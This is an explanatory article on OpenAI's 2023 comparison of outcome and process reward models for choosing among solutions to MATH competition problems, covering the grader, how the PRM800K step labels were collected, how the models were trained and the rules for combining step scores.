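# OpenAI's 2023 process reward model results on competition mathematics

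## The task, the candidate solutions and the two kinds of reward model

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of training a model to judge reasoning. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two at OpenAI on problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A language model produced many solutions to each problem. A second model, the reward model, scored each solution, and the highest-scoring one counted as the answer. The reward model trained with process supervision picked a correct answer on 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained with outcome supervision, according to the conference version of the paper (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024).

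### MATH and its automatic grader

The problems come from MATH, a dataset that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled from American contests such as the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME and described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). It has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus and five difficulty levels. Every problem has a worked solution and a single final answer.

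One of the shorter problems concerns Tom, who owns a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. How many different groups of two can he pick? With one step to a line, the dataset's solution amounts to this:

1. Either both marbles are yellow or they have different colours.
2. Two yellow marbles make 1 group.
3. Two different colours out of four make $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ groups.
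4. The total is 1 + 6 = 7.

Most of the problems are harder than that. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The best language model they tried in 2021 solved 6.9% of the test set. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, reached 33.6% with Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. So in early 2023 MATH was still hard enough that choosing well among many attempts mattered. It has since become much easier for models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a fairly small open model that solved 82.4% of 500 MATH problems without a reward model choosing among its attempts.

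MATH solutions put the final answer in a box, and the original grading program compares the boxed text with the reference answer. It first normalises both strings by ignoring spaces, allowing for a missing unit and treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. *Math Grader*, a documentation page for a copy of OpenAI's grader, shows that OpenAI starts from that normalisation and adds a second test. If the strings still differ, the program passes both expressions to SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, and accepts the answer if SymPy can simplify their difference to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues also used SymPy for Minerva, so that $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ would count as the same number.

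The second test is deliberately conservative, so the grader will sometimes reject a correct answer. If the reference answer is a whole number, the submitted answer must be the number itself, so "6+1" fails against 7. The test also rejects 2/4 where the reference is 1/2, and it never sends SymPy an expression with more than two unknown letters. The grader can also accept wrong answers. For example, the normalisation deletes common units, so "3 minutes" would pass where the reference answer is "3 hours".

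Measurements of other rule-based graders suggest that they reject correct answers much more often than they accept wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested three popular graders on four mathematics datasets, including MATH. More than 99% of the answers that the graders accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct responses. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of such errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a 500-problem version of MATH and accepted no wrong ones. It also cites an audit of a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. OpenAI's grader is a different program, so these rates don't apply to it, but it probably also rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. Its mistakes can affect the experiment at two points, because the same kind of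 check supplies the training labels for one of the two reward models and marks the chosen solutions at the end.

### Picking one solution out of four

Suppose a language model has written four solutions to the marble problem. (The solutions and the scores below are invented for illustration.)

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two yellows make 1 group | Two different colours make 6 groups | 1 + 6 = 7 | 7 |
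| B | Tom has four colours | Two different colours make 6 groups | So there are 6 groups in all | 6 |
| C | Red, green and blue make 3 groups among themselves | Each of them can also go with a yellow, 3 more groups | So there are 6 groups in all | 6 |
| D | Tom has six marbles | Two out of six make 15 groups | So there are 15 groups in all | 15 |

Solution A is right. B and C both leave out the pair of yellows, and D counts the three identical yellows as distinct.

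There are several ways to turn four solutions into one submission. Let $y_1, \dots, y_N$ be the solutions, $f(y_i)$ the final answer of $y_i$, and $r(y_i)$ the score a reward model gives $y_i$.

- **Best-of-N** submits the solution with the highest score, $\arg\max_{y_i} r(y_i)$.
- **Majority voting** uses no reward model and submits the most common final answer, $\arg\max_a \#\{i : f(y_i) = a\}$.
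- **Reward-weighted voting** adds up the scores behind each final answer and submits the answer with the largest total, $\arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, f(y_i)=a} r(y_i)$.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.80, B at 0.50, C at 0.45 and D at 0.05. Best-of-4 submits A, which the grader marks correct. Majority voting submits 6, which is wrong. Reward-weighted voting also submits 6, even though the reward model ranked the four solutions correctly, because the scores of B and C add up to 0.95, more than A's 0.80.

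Majority voting is nonetheless a strong baseline. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as self-consistency and reported that accuracy kept improving as the number of samples went from 1 to 40. Lewkowycz and colleagues raised Minerva's score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3% by voting over 64 samples. They explain that a problem usually has many wrong answers and very few right ones, so wrong solutions are spread across different answers while correct ones agree. Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake in too many samples, as with the forgotten yellows. A reward model is only worth using if it beats voting, which it can do in cases like this.

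### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the ORM to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one the ORM ranked highest. This improved performance about as much as making the language model 30 times bigger would have.

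In the marble example, A is labeled "correct" and the other three "incorrect". These labels take almost no effort to obtain, because the grader produces them. But B's label covers two good steps along with the bad one, and the ORM has to learn from many examples what was wrong. The label can also be misleading. If a solution E reasoned that Tom has six marbles, added one for no reason and answered 7, it would get the same label as A. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. These spurious solutions train an ORM to give bad arguments high scores.

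A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict, after each step, whether that step is correct. B's labels would be "correct, correct, incorrect". D's would stop at "correct, incorrect" because OpenAI gives no feedback past the first mistake. E would be marked incorrect at the step where an extra marble appears without explanation. To rank whole solutions, one must combine the PRM's step scores into a single solution score, usually by multiplying them. The labels are expensive because people have to read the solutions, since no simple program can tell whether an intermediate step in ordinary mathematical prose is right.

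### An earlier comparison that came out nearly even

In 2023 it was far from obvious that the more expensive process labels were worth their cost. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had compared the two kinds of reward model on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). For each test problem, they took 96 solutions from a language model fine-tuned on worked examples and chose among them by reward-weighted voting. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM. Paid annotators also looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind correct answers and found them in 4.4% of cases with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, but they disagreed so much that the difference means little.

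Some features of that study made a tie likely. The PRM had only 1,560 labelled solutions to learn from, with 9,856 step labels in all, so Uesato and colleagues started its training from the finished ORM. The two reward models were therefore closely related. The problems may also have helped the ORM. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the predictions of reward models trained on outcomes agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the outcome labels themselves, which they thought might be a peculiarity of GSM8K. If an ORM already behaves much like a PRM, training on step labels can add little.

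Lightman and colleagues kept DeepMind's method but used a stronger model, the harder problems of MATH, and about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly eighty times as many labels as DeepMind had. They attribute the earlier tie to the small amount of step supervision, based on their small-scale experiment. The large experiment alone could not show which of the three changes mattered, because they were all made at once.

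### The models

OpenAI ran the comparison at two model sizes. The large models all come from the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict the next token and had not been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage that tunes a chat assistant to people's preferences. The small models have a similar design, but OpenAI used roughly 200 times less computation to pretrain them. It used the small models for experiments that would need too many labels for people to provide.

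OpenAI first trained both sizes of model further on MathMix, a mathematics dataset of about 1.5 billion tokens. Lightman and colleagues took the idea from Minerva, whose training set of web pages and scientific papers was about 25 times larger, but they filtered MathMix more heavily for problem-solving. It contains problems with solutions, informal discussion of mathematics, synthetic data, and about 500 million tokens of what the paper lists as "critiques grading data". The listed parts add up to closer to 1.8 billion tokens than 1.5 billion. The large models trained on MathMix twice, and the small ones trained six times on a version without the critiques. OpenAI searched MathMix for text matching the MATH test problems, though such a search can miss reworded problems.

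The generator is the model that writes the candidate solutions, and there is one at each size. To make each one, the team showed the base model a few worked examples, had it solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with the right final answer, and fine-tuned the base model on these for one epoch (a single pass through the data). The fine-tuning was meant only to teach the generator to put each step on its own line, so that the steps would be easy to separate.

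The generator's solutions read like a student thinking aloud. One problem asks for the mean test score in a class of 30, where 20 pupils scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. The generator correctly sets up the sum 80·20 + 90·8 + 100·2, but wrongly simplifies it to 80·(20+1) + 90·8 + 100 and gets a mean of 83.33 instead of 84. The large PRM gave the faulty step a low score. The error was uncharacteristic, since 93.5% of the generator's samples on this problem reach the right final answer (its pass rate), and a majority vote would have been enough to select that answer.

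The task of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100° is at the other extreme, with a pass rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about two of the 1,860 solutions that OpenAI sampled for each test problem would be correct. A majority vote would almost certainly pick a wrong answer, but the PRM ranked a correct solution first. Lightman and colleagues say they chose this example to show the PRM at its best, so it demonstrates that the PRM can find a rare correct solution, but not how often it does.

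### What the test leaves out

All the reward models of one size choose from the same generator's solutions, so differences between generators don't affect the comparison. OpenAI never trained the generator on the rewards, although the team calls that a natural next step, so the comparison doesn't test how well the reward models work in training. A reward model that picks well from a fixed set of solutions may do worse when used to train a generator, because the training rewards the generator for any mistake the reward model overlooks. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement of 31 May 2023, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that nobody knew how far the results would hold outside mathematics.

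The other restriction is that a reward model gets credit only for the final answer of the solution it picks. If the ORM chooses solution E, with its lucky extra marble, and the PRM chooses solution A, both score a point. This measure is closer to what an ORM learns to predict than to what a PRM learns, so it should favour the ORM if it favours either. That makes a PRM's win on final answers more impressive, but the score doesn't show how many of the solutions that earned a point were sound throughout. Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct answers, but the best-of-N scores in the OpenAI study do not include this check.

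## How the human step labels in PRM800K were collected

OpenAI released the human step ratings used to train its large PRM as PRM800K. Each line in the dataset's files holds a problem, one solution and one labeller's ratings. The documentation includes an annotated record that shows most of what the labellers did.

### One solution from start to finish

The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The answer is 40,000. The generator wrote a 16-step solution that ends with 320,000, which can't be right, since no factor of 200,000 is larger than 200,000. A labeller worked through it on 22 January 2023, with these results:

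| Step | What the generator wrote | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It wants the largest whole number that divides both | 0 |
| 2 | One way is to factor both numbers into primes and compare | 0 |
| 3 | $200{,}000 = 2^5 \cdot 10^4 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4$ | −1 |
| 4–16 | It factors 20!, then combines the two factorisations | none |

Step 3 is false because $2^5 \cdot 10^4$ is 320,000. The correct factorisation of 200,000 is $2^6 \cdot 5^5$. The labeller stopped there, and the record gives the finish reason as "found_error". Steps 4 to 13 factor 20! correctly, but they have no ratings, so the PRM learns nothing from them.

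After finding the mistake, the labeller also rated four alternative versions of step 3, all written by the model. One set out the same false factorisation as a "factor tree" and got −1. The other three got 0. Two of these were true remarks about factorials, and one only proposed drawing a factor tree. The record therefore holds seven ratings, five of them 0 and two −1. The whole task took 278 seconds.

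Under the instructions, after the first mistake, labellers also rated how far the solution had got and judged model-written explanations of the mistake. If none of the explanations was adequate, they wrote their own. The record format has no field for this work.

The record includes the score that OpenAI's PRM of the time gave the solution. It was about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the PRM had evidently detected a problem.

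### What the three ratings mean

The ratings +1, 0 and −1 stand for positive, neutral and negative. In the main text, Lightman and colleagues say a neutral label indicates ambiguity. A labeller might use it for a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. Their appendix gives a tighter definition, in which a neutral step fits its context, is reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a reader can easily verify. A positive step does all this and also makes progress towards the solution, while any other step is negative.

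The two descriptions of "neutral" don't match, since a misleading step isn't the same as a correct step that adds nothing. The annotated record fits the appendix better, because restating the aim of the problem isn't ambiguous but doesn't bring the solution any closer. The instructions to labellers, which call the three ratings "Great", "Okay" and "Bad", also follow the appendix. Their examples of "Okay" include repeating a fact, complaining that the problem is hard and offering encouragement. The instructions also say that the line between "Okay" and "Bad" can be fuzzy, and that labellers should pick one without worrying about being fully systematic. Some ambiguous steps must therefore have been labelled neutral. OpenAI kept the label so that it could decide later whether to count such steps as right or wrong.

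Whether a step counts as progress depends partly on when it comes. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of $2^{10000}$, and a solution starts by listing the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first steps are useful, so they are labelled positive. If the list continues with no mention that the digits repeat, the later steps are labelled neutral. The instructions put the change somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$ and leave the exact point to the labeller.

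A step could be rated negative even if it was true. Labellers were to give a negative rating to any step that they couldn't check in about 30 seconds or that called for pencil and paper, on the grounds that the model hadn't explained it well enough. Steps that went in circles or led straight into an obvious dead end were also negative. Labellers could rate a step positive even when the idea eventually failed, as long as a sensible person might have tried it and it wasn't obviously hopeless, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. The PRM therefore learns to predict whether a careful reader would accept a step at that point in the solution, which is close to predicting whether the step is correct but not identical to it.

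The rules also affect which step is labelled as the first mistake. One example in the instructions rewrites $x^2 + x = 0$ as $x(x+1) = 0$, notes that if $x$ is not 0 one can divide by $x$ to get $x + 1 = 0$, and answers $x = -1$. The answer is incomplete because $x = 0$ also works. But the division step is true as stated, so the labeller should rate it positive or neutral and rate the final answer negative. Solution B to the marble problem is similar, since nothing in it is false until the last step.

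DeepMind's earlier study defined mistakes more narrowly than OpenAI's did. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that one would have to undo to reach the right solution. A true but badly explained step would probably pass under that rule and fail under OpenAI's. The two studies' step labels therefore differ slightly in what they measure, as well as in number.

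### What the labellers knew

Rating these steps takes some mathematical training. In a 2023 talk for OpenAI, Hunter Lightman said the team found mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted a job like a teaching assistantship at slightly better pay. He expected recruiting to be more difficult for harder mathematics, since few people can judge solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

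Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem but not the worked solution from MATH, although the released records contain both. Lightman and colleagues withheld the worked solution to avoid biasing labellers towards one way of solving the problem. They supplied the answer because it can help labellers clear up their misunderstandings. For instance, a labeller who has misread the problem may notice that their result doesn't match the answer.

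Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind had shown its annotators the reference solution. A reference makes checking easier, but less so when the model's solution takes a different route. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) provides some evidence for this from six language models, which were asked to find the first wrong step in solutions from PRM800K. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the step that the human labeller had marked in 39.3% of cases when it saw only the problem and the solution, 43.7% when it also saw the reference solution from MATH, and 49.4% when it first rewrote the reference to follow the steps of the solution under review. People may behave differently, and the experiment doesn't show that a reference biases anyone, but it suggests that OpenAI's labellers lost less by not having one than one might think.

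The final answer also affects how labellers read a solution. A labeller who knows that 320,000 is wrong knows there must be a mistake and will keep looking for it, but may read less closely when the final answer is right. That would matter most for spurious solutions, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Phase 1: choosing among alternative steps

OpenAI collected the labels in two phases with different tasks. In phase 1, the labeller and the model built a solution together. The model often proposed several versions of the next step, and the labeller rated all of them. The solution then continued from one of the good ones. If every proposal was bad, the labeller could write the next step instead.

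*Excerpt from OpenAI's PRM800K process supervision dataset* (Birch-san, 2023) reproduces one of these records, from July 2022. The problem is to count the positive two-digit integers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. (They are 10, 18, 26 and so on up to 98, so the answer is 12.) The model generated seven possible first steps, three of which were slightly different wordings of the task as finding numbers two more than a multiple of 8. The labeller rated one of the three positive and the other two neutral. The solution continued from another proposal, that such numbers have the form 8n + 2, and tried n = 1 and n = 2. For the next step the model again generated seven proposals, three of which were identical: "Let's try n=3." The labeller used none of the seven and instead wrote a step to keep going until a three-digit number appears. The model's next step stated that this happens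 at n = 13. The model then proposed the wrong answer 13 several times before giving 12.

The finished solution has 11 steps. The labeller gave 35 ratings and wrote one step by hand, which took about 18 minutes. The ratings averaged 31 seconds each, compared with 40 seconds in the record about 20!, but the work was slow because so many of them went to near-copies of the same sentence. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in this way, either in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress, or in bad steps that needed constant help from the labeller. Phase 1 produced only about 40,000 labels, 5% of the filtered dataset.

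### Phase 2: stopping at the first mistake

In phase 2, the model wrote the whole solution in advance. The labeller read through it and stopped at the first negative step, as with the problem about 20!, or at the end if there was no mistake. Stopping early keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simpler. Labellers no longer had to steer a solution to the right answer, and they didn't write steps of their own. A labeller could also end a task by reporting the problem as broken, or by giving up because it was taking too long or the instructions didn't settle the case.

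OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, the team discarded the labels it had collected for quality control and those from tasks the labeller could not complete. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The filter removed about a quarter of the data, partly because every labeller received the same quality-control solutions, so the raw files contain many copies of them. The dataset is named after the filtered count, but the release contains the raw labels, so anyone who wants OpenAI's training set has to filter them first.

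The 12,000 problems are the 7,500 MATH training problems plus 4,500 that OpenAI moved from the test set. In his talk, Lightman mentioned a million labels on solutions to 12,500 problems, which would be all of MATH, including the 500 problems that OpenAI kept for testing. Labellers probably worked on those 500 too, since Srivatsa and colleagues count 2,077 wrong solutions in a part of PRM800K set aside for testing.

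The two phases produced very different mixtures of right and wrong:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps that are correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

In phase 1, most solutions end correctly because the labellers steered them there, but the rejected proposals stay in the data and lower the share of correct steps. In phase 2, most solutions end incorrectly but a larger share of steps is correct, because OpenAI chose wrong-answer solutions that its PRM at the time scored highly. The phase 2 solutions that do end correctly are ones that the team added by hand or that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected.

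Most solutions in PRM800K are wrong, but most of the labelled steps are correct because wrong solutions usually start well. According to Srivatsa and colleagues, the wrong solutions average 13.3 steps, with the first mistake at step 5.8 on average. If the first mistake is at step 6, the labeller marks five steps as acceptable and one as wrong, so 83% of the labels are favourable. The actual share is lower, at 74.1%, probably because labellers also rated alternatives at the point of the mistake, and many of those were wrong too. In the record about 20!, five of the seven ratings are 0 and two are −1, which makes 71% correct if neutral steps count as correct.

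The same averages imply that more than half of a typical wrong solution is unlabelled. The PRM is therefore trained on many more examples of how solutions begin than of how they end, and on very few examples of sound reasoning after a mistake, such as the factorisation of 20! in steps 4 to 13.

Besides the labels, OpenAI released the instructions for both phases, the grading program, the list of training and test problems, and the scored solutions from the large comparison of the two reward models. It did not release the reward models themselves. The release is under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse.

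### Quality control

OpenAI screened prospective labellers with a test of 30 solutions that its researchers had already labelled. To pass, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. In each later round of phase 2, labellers also received 10 to 20 solutions with known labels, hidden among the ordinary ones. These checks can catch people who misunderstand the task or become careless over time.

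The checks are less informative about how accurate the 800,000 labels are. A labeller could pass the screening test while disagreeing with the researchers on a quarter of it. Some of those disagreements would be harmless, such as whether a step was positive or neutral, but others could be about whether a step was wrong. The checks also use the researchers' labels as the correct answers, so they can't reveal the researchers' own mistakes.

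At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues instead had two annotators label the same solution in 20% of cases. They then removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which cut their data by about 20%. Double labelling shows how much the labels depend on who does the labelling. It misses errors that both annotators make, such as a shared misreading of the instructions, which a comparison with the researchers' labels would catch. Anyone can make a similar comparison between labellers with PRM800K, but only on the quality-control solutions that all of them saw. The raw files mark these solutions and identify each labeller.

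Some labels are plainly wrong. In the record that Birch-san copied, one of the seven proposals at the step where the labeller gave up is that 8·3 + 2 = 26 is a three-digit integer. The labeller rated this false statement neutral when it should have been negative. Two other proposals at the same step falsely claim, in almost the same words, that every number of the form 8n + 2 has two digits, yet the labeller rated one −1 and the other 0. Perhaps the labeller had stopped reading closely after seeing "Let's try n=3." for the third time. A single record can't show how common such slips are, and this one is from phase 1, which supplied only a twentieth of the filtered labels. Phase 2 labellers had fewer near-identical sentences to read, which may have made such slips rarer.

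## How the reward models are trained and how a whole solution gets one score

OpenAI built both kinds of reward model from the language models it had already trained on MathMix, so an ORM and a PRM of the same size start from the same model. They differ in what they learn to predict and in how their predictions become the single score used in best-of-N.

### Training the outcome reward model

The ORM makes a prediction at every token of a solution (a token is a word or piece of a word). During training, the target for every prediction is the label of the whole solution, either "correct" or "incorrect". Solution B to the marble problem leaves out the pair of yellows, so every token in it has the target "incorrect", even those in the true opening line, that Tom has four colours.

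The same line could also open a correct solution, where its target would be "correct". At that point, the ORM can at best predict how often solutions that begin this way turn out right. Only the prediction at the last token takes the whole solution into account, and OpenAI uses that prediction as the solution's score.

The training solutions are plain samples from the generator at temperature 1.0, so the model draws each token with the probability it assigns to that token. Lightman and colleagues did not balance the numbers of right and wrong solutions. They mostly followed the training method of Cobbe and colleagues, but they trained for only one epoch and dropped the next-token prediction objective that the earlier verifiers had also been trained on. They also did not use dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to reduce overfitting. Most other settings made little difference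 within a reasonable range.

### Training the process reward model

At the end of each step, the PRM outputs one token that stands for positive, neutral or negative, so the task has the same form as ordinary next-token prediction and needs no special training software. Let $x$ be the problem, $s_1, \dots, s_k$ the steps so far and $c_k$ the labeller's rating of step $k$. Training maximises

$$\sum_k \log p(c_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_k),$$

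where the sum runs over the steps that have a rating. In the record about 20!, only the first three of the 16 steps count.

A language model's prediction at any point depends only on the text before it, so a PRM can score every step of a finished solution in one pass. This takes about as much compute as running an ORM of the same size.

Lightman and colleagues chose the training settings by trial on roughly the first tenth of PRM800K. Training was stable only with low learning rates, meaning small changes to the model at each update. They attributed this to the difference between classifying steps and the text prediction the model had done before. They trained all their PRMs for two epochs. The second epoch helped on the small datasets from early in the project and mattered less as the data grew, but they kept it for consistency.

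The different numbers of epochs probably didn't put the ORM at a disadvantage. Using Google's PaLM 2 models, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) also got better results with one epoch for an ORM and two for a PRM (*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*). On MATH, their ORM did best after only a fifth of an epoch.

### What the step labels add

Lightman and colleagues stop labeling steps at the first mistake because labels on later steps would give the PRM a bigger information advantage over a model trained on outcome labels. They argue that for a correct solution, an outcome label and a full set of step labels carry the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, both show that there is a mistake somewhere, and the step labels add only where the first one is.

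The location of the first mistake can carry much more information than the outcome label. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If 10% of the solutions to a hard problem are correct, an outcome label carries only about 0.47 bits, because "incorrect" was already the likely label. Wrong solutions in PRM800K have about 13 steps on average, and the position of the first mistake among 13 steps carries up to $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$ bits. Lightman and colleagues argue similarly, without these numbers, that most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so one more "incorrect" label gives the ORM little information, and the ORM still has to infer which step was wrong. They believe this explains the PRM's strong performance. Stopping the labels at the first mistake therefore limits the PRM's information advantage over the ORM but doesn't remove it.

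The actual labels differed by more than this argument implies, because outcome labels are wrong about spurious solutions such as E, whose extra marble happened to give the right answer. In his talk for OpenAI, Hunter Lightman attributed part of the PRM's lead to these false positives. He thought the rest came from denser feedback, and that an ORM might close that part of the gap with a lot more data.

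The human labels also contain more than the position of the first mistake, and the ORM gets nothing comparable. Even in a correct solution, the labels separate steps that make progress from those that don't, and they include ratings of alternatives to a faulty step. These extra ratings probably make up a good part of the training data, which has almost 11 labels per solution although the first mistake comes around step 6 on average.

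Lightman and colleagues also defend the stopping rule because it keeps the labeling work similar. Without an answer key, checking whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake, so both kinds of label take about the same work. This is a good argument for fields without answer keys, but MATH has them, so outcome labels take almost no work. In the large comparison, OpenAI used this to train the ORM on many more solutions than the PRM, chosen in a different way, so the comparison was not like for like even with the stopping rule.

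### Combining the step scores

OpenAI defines a PRM's solution score as the probability that every step is correct. For a solution $y$ with $K$ steps,

$$S(y) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k, \qquad p_k = p_k(\text{positive}) + p_k(\text{neutral}).$$

Multiplying the step probabilities can work even when the steps aren't independent. The probability that all the steps are correct equals the probability that the first is correct, times the probability that the second is correct given that the first is, and so on. Because labelling stopped at the first mistake, the PRM's training examples almost always show a step that follows acceptable ones, so the PRM learns roughly these conditional probabilities.

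Lightman and colleagues tried two changes to this rule. One replaces the product with the minimum, so that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The other counts neutral as negative, so that $p_k$ is the probability of a positive label alone. With the PRM choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the four combinations solved these shares of the test problems:

| | Product | Minimum |
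|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst scoring rules are four problems apart on the 500-problem test. OpenAI used the best of the four rules for the rest of the work. Because the team compared the rules on the test problems themselves, the headline figure of 78.2% is slightly inflated. But even the worst rule beats the ORM's 72.4% by five percentage points, so the choice of rule can't account for the PRM's lead.

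Counting neutral steps as negative did little harm, which is a little surprising. In the record about 20!, the labeller rated both opening steps neutral. Under this rule, an accurate PRM would give such steps scores near 0, and the product would be tiny even if the rest of the solution was sound. Perhaps most solutions to a problem open with similar neutral steps, so the rule lowers all their scores about equally.

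### The bias against long solutions

The rules can still rank two solutions differently. Suppose a short solution has eight steps, where one in the middle scores 0.80 and the other seven score 0.99. A long solution has twenty steps that all score 0.98. The table includes some rules that later studies tried. The geometric mean is the $K$th root of the product, which removes the effect of length.

| Rule | Short solution | Long solution | Choice |
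|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.75 | 0.67 | Short |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.98 | Long |
| Geometric mean | 0.96 | 0.98 | Long |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.97 | 0.98 | Long |
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.98 | Short |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.98 | Short |
| Sum | 7.73 | 19.60 | Long |

If the step scores are accurate probabilities, the product is the better basis for choosing. The short solution has a 75% chance of being right throughout and the long one only 67%, because twenty steps leave more room for mistakes. But a PRM may also give 0.98 to a step that is plainly correct, such as a restatement of the problem. Each such step lowers the product by 2%, and twenty of them lower it by a third, even though they don't make a mistake any more likely. Splitting one line of algebra into two can lower the product in the same way.

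Lightman and colleagues describe this bias against solutions with more steps as slight. They also report that their large PRM somewhat favoured positive labels. That pushes step scores closer to 1, which would have kept the length penalty small.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested how much the correction for length matters by comparing the product with the geometric mean. The study used OpenAI's 500 test problems, 32 solutions to each from the open model QwQ-32B-Preview, and a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team. The two methods picked different solutions on 216 problems, but the product got 372 of the 500 right and the geometric mean 369. On 149 of the 216, both picks were correct. Methods with similar accuracy can therefore often disagree about which solution is best, and some of OpenAI's four versions may have disagreed just as often.

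In another test, Zheng deleted one step from a solution, had the PRM score the shortened version, and replaced a different candidate with it. This changed which solution was selected more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points across seven reward models and two datasets. This is probably because deleting a step removes a factor below 1, which can raise the product even when the argument now has a gap. The difference was much smaller for the Qwen PRM. On 302 of the MATH problems, the selected solution changed 17 times with the product and 11 times with the geometric mean.

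Some later work uses the geometric mean from the start. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers PRMs for problems that include images, reports that the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of several rules for choosing one solution out of eight.

### When the choice of rule matters

With labels like OpenAI's, the product and the minimum should usually agree. Each score rates one step, so a mistake that the PRM detects brings both close to 0, and a solution in which it detects no mistake scores well on both. The two rules differ mainly when the PRM gives steps intermediate scores.

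Many later PRMs learned from automatic labels because human labels are expensive. In Monte Carlo labelling, a language model finishes the solution from a given step several times, and a program counts how often it reaches the right final answer. A soft label is the share of attempts that succeed. A hard label is usually "correct" if at least one attempt succeeds and "incorrect" if none does.

Soft labels measure how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is correct. A sound but unusual first step may get a low soft label because the model rarely continues from it successfully. As an invented example, suppose a PRM trained on soft labels gives the four steps of a correct solution 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and those of a wrong solution 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The wrong solution scores higher by product (0.08 to 0.06) and by minimum (0.3 to 0.2), while the correct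 one scores higher by maximum and by last step.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They labelled each step using 32 attempts on GSM8K and 8 on MATH, trained PRMs on the soft labels and compared ten scoring rules. The product and the minimum did much worse than the maximum, and also worse than an ORM. Summing the steps' log-odds, $\log \frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$, also worked well. Like the maximum, this rule gives a lot of weight to scores close to 1.

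They then varied the labels and the rule separately, in a smaller experiment on GSM8K with three open models of 7 billion parameters. Two of these had extra training on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Labels | Rule | Llemma | Llemma with MetaMath | Mistral with MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Maximum | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
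| Soft | Minimum | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Hard | Maximum | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Hard | Minimum | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

In all three models, the better rule for scoring a solution depends on how the steps were labeled. Soft labels underrate sound steps from which the model fails to reach the right answer, so the lowest step score can be misleading. The highest score can be misleading with hard labels, which overrate bad steps if a lucky attempt still reached the right answer. With human labels, using the highest score would make little sense, since most wrong solutions begin with several correct steps and so contain at least one score near 1.

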